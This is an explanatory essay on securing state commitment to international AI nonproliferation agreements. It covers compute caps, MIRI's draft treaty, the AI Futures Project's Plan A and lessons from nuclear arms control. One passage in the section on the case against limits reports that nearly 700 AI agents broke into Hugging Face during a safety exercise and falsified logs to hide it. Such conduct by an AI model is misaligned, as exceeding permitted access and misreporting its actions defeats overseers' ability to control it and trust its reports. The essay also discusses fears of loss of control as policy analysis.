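# Securing government commitment to international AI nonproliferation agreements

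## What states would be asked to give up, and what counts as commitment

An AI nonproliferation agreement is an agreement between states that restricts the development of advanced artificial intelligence, its spread to others, or both. The name comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set out to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Several groups have published drafts of an AI counterpart, but in early December 2026 no binding agreement limited the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Much of the debate is really about something beyond the present frontier: superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so an American statement about SI may concern quite ordinary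 software.)

Developers train a modern AI system by using specialised chips to run a very large mathematical model over huge amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and a thief can copy the weights like any other file. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight"; others keep them secret and sell access to the model. Another developer can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a different model on its outputs.

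Computing power is called compute for short, and the size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. Training a model that is small by current standards, with seven billion weights and two trillion fragments of data, takes a little under 10²³ FLOP.

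### Two kinds of limit

A development limit is a rule on what a party may itself build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence), includes one for AI models that already exist when the treaty enters into force. Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training these models, which is the further training that developers give a model after its first, general training. The drafters' reason is that the weights of many such models are already public, so governments can't stop people from using them but can still stop people from changing them greatly.

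A transfer limit restricts what a party may let others obtain, such as chips, weights or algorithms. The United States already applies one unilaterally by restricting China's access to high-end chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processor, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. An agreement would turn a national rule like this into a shared one, so that a buyer could not simply go to another supplier country.

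Which of the two a government prefers depends largely on whether it is ahead or behind. For the leading country, a transfer limit reduces chip sales somewhat but extends its lead, while a development limit constrains it before anyone else. "We must stay ahead," Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC in November 2026 (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). For a country in second place, a transfer limit could keep it there, while a development limit at least stops the leader from advancing further. China still might not sign a development limit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, and a state that expects to catch up may dislike a cap as much as the leader does. Countries without frontier developers have the least to lose from a development limit but a good deal to lose from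 a transfer limit, since they buy their chips and models abroad.

A government can enforce a transfer limit at its own ports and on its own companies, but to trust a development limit, it has to know what goes on in a rival's data centres. The rival will want to look into the government's data centres in return.

### Steps of commitment

"Agreement" covers very different undertakings. Roughly in order of what they cost a government, they are:

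1. Declaration. Leaders announce a shared aim. They can drop it later without breaking any law.
2. Signature. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not yet bind the state to the treaty's rules, though the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
3. Ratification. The state accepts the rules as binding in international law. In the United States a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so a determined minority can block a treaty.
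4. Domestic law. Companies train most frontier models, and a treaty between states usually puts no duty on a company until a legislature or regulator does.
5. Acceptance of inspection. Outsiders get to see what the state's laboratories do. Under MIRI's draft, staff of an international technical body would have access to the training data of monitored runs, subject to restrictions.
6. Staying in when it hurts. The state keeps to the rules although a rival seems to be cheating, or a valuable product is waiting behind the limit, and although the treaty's withdrawal clause offers a lawful way out.

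The steps are ordered by how much they burden a state, not by when they happen. A country can pass a law without a treaty, but Britain has chosen the opposite order. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes a government that wants common international safeguards before it introduces its own AI law. Still, the fourth step tends to delay even modest promises. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, each would need a domestic system requiring its companies to report them.

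President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The public knows of the agreement from Bessent's interview, and VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included it. This declaration is the weakest kind of commitment within the first step, and it concerns the use of AI, so it doesn't limit development or transfer.

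Weak agreements sometimes lead to binding ones. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomatic forum AI Safety Connect, cites the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Seven weeks later researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and within about two years governments had agreed to the binding Montreal Protocol. Miailhe hopes AI will follow the same sequence, from voluntary pledges to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Ozone was an easier case, though, because industry had substitutes for the chemicals within reach and nobody thought a lead in refrigerants would give a country a decisive military advantage.

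### Why most proposals work through compute

MIRI's draft treaty caps the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, although the underlying concern is what the model can do. Its drafters write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". But capabilities can be observed only after training, when the forbidden model already exists, and tests may miss them even then. An inspector can estimate FLOP before training from the number of chips and how long they will run.

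The substitute becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because developers get the same ability from fewer operations and a fixed ceiling permits more capable systems each year. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and provides for adjusting the FLOP thresholds. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) starts from development and deployment rather than chips, and argues for constraints on both that outsiders can verify and audit.

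Compute remains an attractive thing to limit because so few companies supply it. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips, and TSMC makes more than 90% of them, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Among chip designers, Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Nvidia's main source of fast memory is SK Hynix of South Korea. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* reports that Nvidia is paying to expand packaging capacity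 at another firm, but that firm is also Taiwanese. A handful of governments could therefore jointly enforce a limit on chip transfers.

Large training sites are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 contained 200,000 chips, used about $7 billion of hardware and drew 300 megawatts. The largest sites have grown since. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that satellites can track such sites, and cites analysts at the Federation of American Scientists who used freely available images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

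This argument works for frontier training runs but is much weaker for low compute ceilings. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Assuming real training achieves 40% of that, 200,000 H100s would use up MIRI's post-training allowance of 10²³ FLOP in about twenty minutes, and a hundred would use it up in a month. A hundred chips fit in a small room and can't be detected by satellite, so enforcing a limit that low requires knowing where chips went after they left the factory.

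Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs and production records as of October 2026, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Many articles still quote Epoch AI's May 2025 figures of about three-quarters and 15%, which are based on the performance of known computing clusters rather than the amount of compute supplied. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

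The figure for China is especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (an H100-equivalent is computing power equal to one H100 chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be around a third of the country's total. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both smuggled and rented chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only to within a factor of ten. That would be a sixth, rather than a tenth, of the world total of 17.1 million given in a 2026 report from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, though the two counts may differ in date and method. This uncertainty matters for bargaining because parties to a cap on chips would want to know what each side holds at the start. Smuggling and foreign rental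 on this scale also make transfer limits less useful to the states that impose them.

### The case for limits and the case against

The main fear among those who want limits is that people will lose control of the systems. Miotti argues that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, that no human could direct it, and that developers don't understand the inner workings of even today's models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, is more guarded. According to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, a repost of a Reuters report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the institute before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. In the letter, the institute judged that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" but stressed that this was highly uncertain. Misuse is a more immediate worry.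 Burnham told the committee that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Another fear is the race itself. A developer or government that slows down alone must expect a rival to carry on, and fear of the rival's breakthrough could push a state towards sabotage or war. These fears don't all support the same rule. A government that worries about misuse can ask for limits on transfers and still trust itself with the technology. But if the danger is loss of control, only a limit on development helps, because the government's own laboratories are as dangerous as anyone's.

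Opponents answer that limits would forfeit enormous benefits. Trump, quoted by Frudd, is open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Some opponents also fear losing the American lead in AI. Bessent argues that American frontier laboratories are the best defence against attacks that he blames on Chinese models, so in his view a cap would remove that defence along with the threat. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) contends that arms control has succeeded only between equals and that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. Other critics fear concentrated power, because any exemption leaves somebody in possession of the permitted systems, and the few states that control the chip supply would in effect decide who else gets computing power. Many also doubt the danger. Miailhe, who favours a slowdown, grants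 that scientists still disagree about the scale of catastrophic risk. The losses from a limit, by contrast, would be immediate. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the danger as purely hypothetical.

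### Early December 2026

By then the United States and China had agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, along with the unwritten understanding on military decisions, but Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA quotes him. The two countries had not yet made a joint declaration on limits to frontier development, which would be only a first step. Britain, which holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, was seeking a "Manchester Compact" on human control, transparency, independent evaluation and beneficial use, and Burnham planned to outline his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later in December. *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati daily Al Bayan, notes that the compact was still only a British proposal, was not binding and did not aim to halt development. Chatham House's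 *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that it needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. Some companies had gone further than their governments. Anthropic had put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks and asked for federal legislation, and OpenAI had proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles technology companies launched with King Charles III on 4 December were not meant to shape regulation.

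## Draft texts: what the proposed agreements would require

Two groups have published detailed proposals for what states would agree to. MIRI published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. After each numbered article, the drafters explain their choices and cite precedents. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story that follows the world year by year after the United States and China strike a bargain, called Plan A, in 2029. More than a dozen supplements explain how the parts of the bargain would work. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, became known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which the race to superintelligence ends either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power.

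Drafting an agreement is a good way to test whether its terms work together. Drafters of a cap on training soon find that it needs a register of chips, that the register needs rules for chip factories, and that they must decide what happens when the two biggest members disagree. But drafting doesn't test whether governments would sign, because neither drafting group had to bargain with a state that wanted something different.

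### MIRI's ceiling on training

Article I bans the parties from developing superintelligence "by any means". They must also stop anyone in their territory from developing it, and must support, or at least not obstruct, other parties' measures against those outside the agreement. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test a model for that ability, so under Article II the parties will presume that any project that breaks the training limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer meant to build. The agreement therefore restricts developers mainly through the numerical limits in Article IV.

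Developers may use up to 10²² FLOP to train a model without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run in advance, disclose their code and data to the agreement's technical body, and use only techniques on an approved list. Nobody may go above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Existing models have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

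These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because it expects algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect. It calls all the numbers in its draft guesses that would need further study.

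A limit on training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew who had the chips, so each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. It would then update its register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Chip factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track their output. Private owners would keep their property, though a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

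The figure of 16 chips rests on a calculation by MIRI's drafters that 16 H100s, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a model that should have been reported, but would struggle to train a forbidden one from scratch. However, half a million dollars' worth of undeclared hardware would be enough to break the limit on retraining a published model, because the cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. The drafters say the figure might have to come down, perhaps to eight chips. A lower figure would close this gap on paper but would be harder to enforce, since the drafters also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

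### Why the draft also restricts research

The least familiar part of MIRI's draft is its restriction on research, which its drafters say is "normally a bad idea". They include it because of an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's figure. After three years at that rate, a developer could stay within the 10²⁴-operation ceiling and train a model that would have needed 27 times as many operations at the start. The safe size for an undeclared cluster would also shrink, from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

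Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. Another such jump could come with little warning. Parties would therefore forbid research that brings more capable general-purpose AI closer, along with research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as ways to train models without large numbers of specialised chips. Work on narrow applications could continue. Perhaps tens of thousands of people at most have the skills for the forbidden research, so the drafters think that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services could keep track of it.

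The research ban would extend state control well beyond what nuclear treaties cover. Enriching uranium requires a physical plant, but much of the restricted research consists of ideas that a few people can discuss in a room. The drafters' case for the ban depends on the claim that AI ability comes from both computing power and algorithms, so if only one is limited, developers can still advance through the other. If algorithms improve mainly through experiments on large numbers of chips, however, a cap on chips would slow that progress too, and the research ban could be narrower than the drafters propose.

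### Who would run it, and what happens to everyone else

The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council. Both would have to agree to every positive decision, and either could veto any decision by the technical body. The Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could remove the Director-General at any time. Other states might join the Council later, but the draft leaves that to negotiation.

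The consensus rule would prevent either Washington or Beijing from loosening the limits alone, but it would also let either one block tighter limits if the danger grew. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. One government could therefore keep the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP even as better algorithms allowed developers to train more capable models below it.

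Smaller countries would accept a good deal of supervision. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either country could refuse. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily sign as a state alongside China. MIRI suggests copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

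Only parties to the treaty could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Parties could sell chips to each other with a presumption of approval, while states outside the treaty would face export controls, then sanctions, and finally "other means" of disrupting a dangerous project. States that joined could also receive security benefits and access to computing power for permitted uses. The drafters compare a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a large-scale nuclear war. If they are right, a treaty that tolerated even one holdout would fail. A government that doubts the comparison would see two great powers demanding that it give up a technology or face the consequences.

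The drafters don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they describe a staged introduction, from confidence-building and transparency measures up to the full agreement. For the chips, they sketch a staggered timetable as an alternative to the single 120-day deadline. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

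### Plan A's slower race

MIRI's draft would hold AI well below the level at which it could take over AI research. Plan A would let AI become more capable before stopping. In its scenario, the American government concludes after a series of alarming advances that it can't control events while the race continues, and its analysts warn that China would carry on if America slowed down alone. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes this turning point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan.

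*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, sets out the first steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all countries stop training new models but keep using existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint regulation. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, an article in the Japanese trade press, gives the later dates. Most of the world's countries join a consortium by 2030. From 2030 to 2035, the consortium keeps AI at or below the level of the best human experts and lets its use spread through the economy. It then holds that ceiling for about five more years while researchers work out how to train honest AI and how to verify that it is honest. From 2040, if those methods work, it relaxes the limits and allows superintelligence. The report covered in the article predicts that, without the deal, AI would have fully automated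 AI research in 2030.

Plan A's most unusual feature is what it calls total research transparency. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and research findings and give outsiders access to their models. Buteau explains in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that companies would have less reason to race for a breakthrough if none could keep it to itself. Dozens of companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders, and each government could see what the others were working on. MIRI's draft would instead have governments forbid much of this research.

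Plan A also has to account for the possibility that the agreement collapses. By then the world would have years' worth of new chips and AI systems as good as the best human experts, and whoever broke away could use those systems to build better ones. Plan A therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side builds new data centres where the other could disable or destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes one arrangement, with Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A government that broke the agreement would then lose the newest part of its computing power, leaving it less to use for building better AI.

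MIRI's draft agreement faces the same problem but offers less protection. It leaves existing chips intact, which MIRI acknowledges could allow a quick breakout. If states dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a country that broke away might need ten years or more to rebuild them. MIRI decided against this because people would lose AI services they already use. The draft instead relies on concentrating chips in known places, which would also make them easier to disable.

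Plan A offers governments much more in return. According to ITmedia, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035 in the scenario, the economy grows at around 100% a year, and the American government pays each citizen a dividend of about $1 million a year. The money comes from charges on the use of AI and robots, with governments auctioning a limited number of permits for new computing power and machines. Other countries receive a share of computing power and robot production, which gives states without a frontier laboratory a reason to join. These projections assume the deal succeeds, and governments would be unwise to budget for them. Still, a leader could tell voters that Plan A would make them richer, which is hardly possible with MIRI's draft.

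| | MIRI's draft | AI Futures Project, Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Leaders come to believe that superintelligence could cause extinction; no date | Alarming AI advances persuade Washington that it has lost control; deal in 2029 |
| What is limited | Training runs, research towards superintelligence, and chips outside declared sites | All new training at first; then AI abilities, with permits for new computing power and robots |
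| Who joins first | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, then most states by 2030 |
| Who regulates | A technical body under a Council on which Washington and Beijing each have a veto | A joint US-Chinese regime within a wider consortium, with research open to the public |
| Penalty | Sanctions and other pressure, then disruption of the project | The other side can disable or destroy the violator's new data centres |
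| End | No fixed date; possibly decades, until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe | Limits relax from 2040 if safety methods work |

### What the authors concede

The conference version of MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in July 2026, still states that "there does not yet exist the political will" for the agreement. MIRI's drafters believe the terms would be enough to hold off superintelligence if states adopted them now, but warn that new methods of building AI could change that. They also acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's technological lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian government. Opponents in Washington object to some of these same drawbacks, so the drafters'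 case depends on persuading people that the risk is large. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement.

The AI Futures Project describes its Plan A scenario as a recommendation, not its best guess about the future. In the launch post for *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan the "least bad plan we currently know of". They think it is plausible enough to aim for, but even in the scenario, governments carry it out imperfectly and barely in time.

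According to ITmedia, the authors put the probability that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 30%. Someone who accepts that estimate might reasonably work for such a deal even if it seemed unlikely to happen. But its chances still matter to an official who has to choose between it and a more modest plan that could pass next year.

### Objections and replies

Friedman thinks the plan confuses what inspectors could see with what governments would accept. He grants that large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than many other things states have tried to control, and that some cooperation with China is possible. But he rejects the suggestion that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", because it ignores many separate political conflicts. For instance, the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though each government would have to agree to host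 another country's most valuable machines and the weapons pointed at them. Semafor's *View* makes a similar complaint more gently, comparing the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would make it more compelling. The AI Futures Project also asks critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans, since most policy proposals look worse once someone writes down in detail how they would succeed. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't answer Friedman. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good choices, which removes most of the politics he is asking about. MIRI's drafters rely on a similar assumption when they predict that leaders would act if they understood the danger, but leaders might understand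 it and still judge that a rival would cheat.

Friedman also objects to the plan to keep data centres vulnerable. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither has to rush to fire. Data centres within easy reach of an enemy have no such protection. In a crisis, or after a false alarm, a government might seize or destroy the other side's machines before it lost its own.

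How serious this is depends partly on whether either country has hidden chips. If each can reach the other's new data centres, the one that strikes first can expect to lose its own in return, and gains little. But a country with a large secret stock of chips would have more computing power left than its rival. The destruction provisions therefore work only as well as the search for undeclared chips, and could reward a country that cheats if that search fails. Even a reliable search wouldn't remove the danger of a false alarm, because a frightened government may strike without expecting to gain anything.

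Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on an AI safety forum, accepts that Plan A would make computing visible and deter a breakaway, but calls this only half of a deal because the plan contains no decision procedures. This gap matters more for Plan A than it would for a simple ban, because the consortium would have to judge repeatedly whether a model had reached the level of the best human experts and, near 2040, whether the safety methods were good enough to let superintelligence go ahead. China and the United States could disagree on all of this in good faith. MIRI's draft at least has rules for such disputes, although its consensus rule could keep the ban in place long after one side had concluded that the danger had passed.

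Plan A's ceiling is also a limit on abilities, which MIRI's draft avoids because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training. A developer aiming for the level of a top expert might therefore overshoot. Increasing training in small steps and publishing the results would probably reduce the overshoot. But MIRI's draft is meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research, while under Plan A the world would have systems at about that level for years.

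People who want a slowdown disagree most sharply over whether to publish research or restrict it. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that openness could be fatal, because researchers might find and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controlling giant data centres would then not help. He wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge, and pointed to the limits that the United States has placed on publishing military radar research since the Second World War. One reply was that Plan A already includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Another was that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims.

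Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve between the United States and China. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm, and each could use it without the other's knowledge. The commenter agreed that this would still be very bad, but said that any delay was worth having. This suggests that secrecy is most useful against small groups and criminals, while openness helps the two governments watch each other. Neither helps much once an algorithm can run on hardware too small to find. MIRI's drafters conclude that governments must prevent the discovery of such algorithms, and they base their research ban on this conclusion.

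Some commenters found Plan A too short as well as too open. Plan A describes an alternative, Plan S, that would stop development for much longer, and a co-author said in the discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Another contributor to the project proposed restricting the supply of chips much more tightly while letting algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The argument for a shorter delay, as hardlyworking1 puts it, is that the longer a pause lasts, the greater the chance that someone secretly builds superintelligence. MIRI's drafters answer that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can always end it early.

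Another concern about MIRI's draft is that a system built to track chips and researchers would be useful to a dictator. MIRI acknowledges this risk and proposes narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. It also argues that the present course is worse, because a handful of people could end up in control of a superintelligence with little public oversight. That argument will only persuade readers who think that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and that someone could control it. If it's a distant prospect, the agreement would create new surveillance powers, with their risk of abuse, to protect against something that might not happen.

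Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the American government, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that he expects the American and Chinese presidents to make a direct deal after an AI accident kills many people, and that the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't exist yet. Such a deal wouldn't need the Senate's approval, but the next president could drop it more easily than a treaty.

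Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events and now says that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to an interview summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum by Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so a slowdown in America would slow China too. One measure he has in mind would make companies spend 80% of their computing power on serving customers, leaving 20% for research and development. MIRI's drafters are less hopeful about acting alone and estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Both could be right, since a company that copies the leader may close the gap quickly and then slow down when there is nothing left to copy. Nobody has tested this, so a president who relied on it would be taking a considerable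 risk.

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to dislike the transparency rules, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on The Washington Post. He also expects an American president to panic about AI one day, and hopes ideas like Plan A will be part of public debate by then.

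## The historical record: why states joined, obeyed and left earlier arms treaties

Unlike the drafters of the AI proposals, the diplomats who negotiated controls on nuclear and biological weapons had to win over reluctant governments. Their successes and failures show what governments have accepted and when they have walked away. The agreements and proposals differed in whom they restrained. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put a whole technology under international ownership. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them, so for those five it mostly limits what they can transfer to others. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids all its members to develop biological weapons, and the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow capped what the two leading powers themselves could deploy.

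### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Baruch (1946) said the United States would give them up in exchange for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous step in the use of atomic energy and license the rest. Countries could run research reactors but not enrichment plants. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, this would have made verification fairly simple, because any government with an enrichment plant would be in clear violation, whatever the plant was for.

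Parts of the plan resemble today's draft AI agreements. Baruch expected the line between dangerous and harmless work to move as science advanced, so he provided for constant review, much as MIRI's draft provides for adjusting its FLOP thresholds. He also worried about breakout. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants on its own soil might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate in the Security Council, so he insisted that no country be able to veto a violator's punishment. The Carnegie Endowment notes that his automatic penalties went much further than the government report his plan was based on.

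Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would first accept inspectors and give up its veto on atomic matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and adding measures to enforce the ban afterwards. He also refused to weaken the veto, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, telegraphed that Gromyko's proposal was disingenuous and obscured the basic issue of inspection.

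A different timetable probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Soviet documents published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Moscow softened its position on inspection in the autumn of 1946. A scientific adviser warned that seeming to oppose verification altogether made the Soviet position look weak, and Stalin approved a new proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies. But he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded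 in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority Baruch had proposed, as *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 LessWrong post, recounts.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, it helps if the technology is disruptive enough to widen the range of possible policies and if there is a sense of crisis in world politics. Both conditions were present a year after Hiroshima, but the Baruch Plan still failed because the Soviet Union, which was behind, expected to catch up. For the same reason, McGuire doubts that China would sign a limit on AI development. Governments may also have to decide about AI without having seen a disaster as obvious as Hiroshima.

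### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal and wanted to keep other countries from getting one. Scheinman (2021) points out that Soviet leaders wanted to bar Germany and Japan from nuclear weapons, and that this helped bring the Soviets into negotiations with the Americans a few years after the Cuban missile crisis. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

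The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but may not pass them on. The others promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let IAEA inspectors check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

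Much of the bargain behind the NPT was not written into the treaty. West Germany and Japan gave up the option of building nuclear weapons under American protection, which made such weapons less necessary and gave the United States something it could withdraw. When South Korea tried to buy a plutonium reprocessing plant from France in the mid-1970s, the United States put the alliance and the financing of a civilian reactor in question, and South Korea dropped the purchase. Congress added a standing threat in 1976 and 1977 with laws that cut aid to many countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology. Some scholars therefore think the superpowers imposed the NPT on everyone else, while others stress the concessions that weaker states obtained before they signed.

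Nobody knows how much the disarmament promise influenced states' decisions to join or stay. Scheinman finds the record largely inconclusive, since Iran and North Korea accelerated their covert programmes in the 1990s and 2000s, while the United States and Russia were cutting their strategic forces. The cuts didn't deter two determined governments, but other members might not have joined or stayed without the promise.

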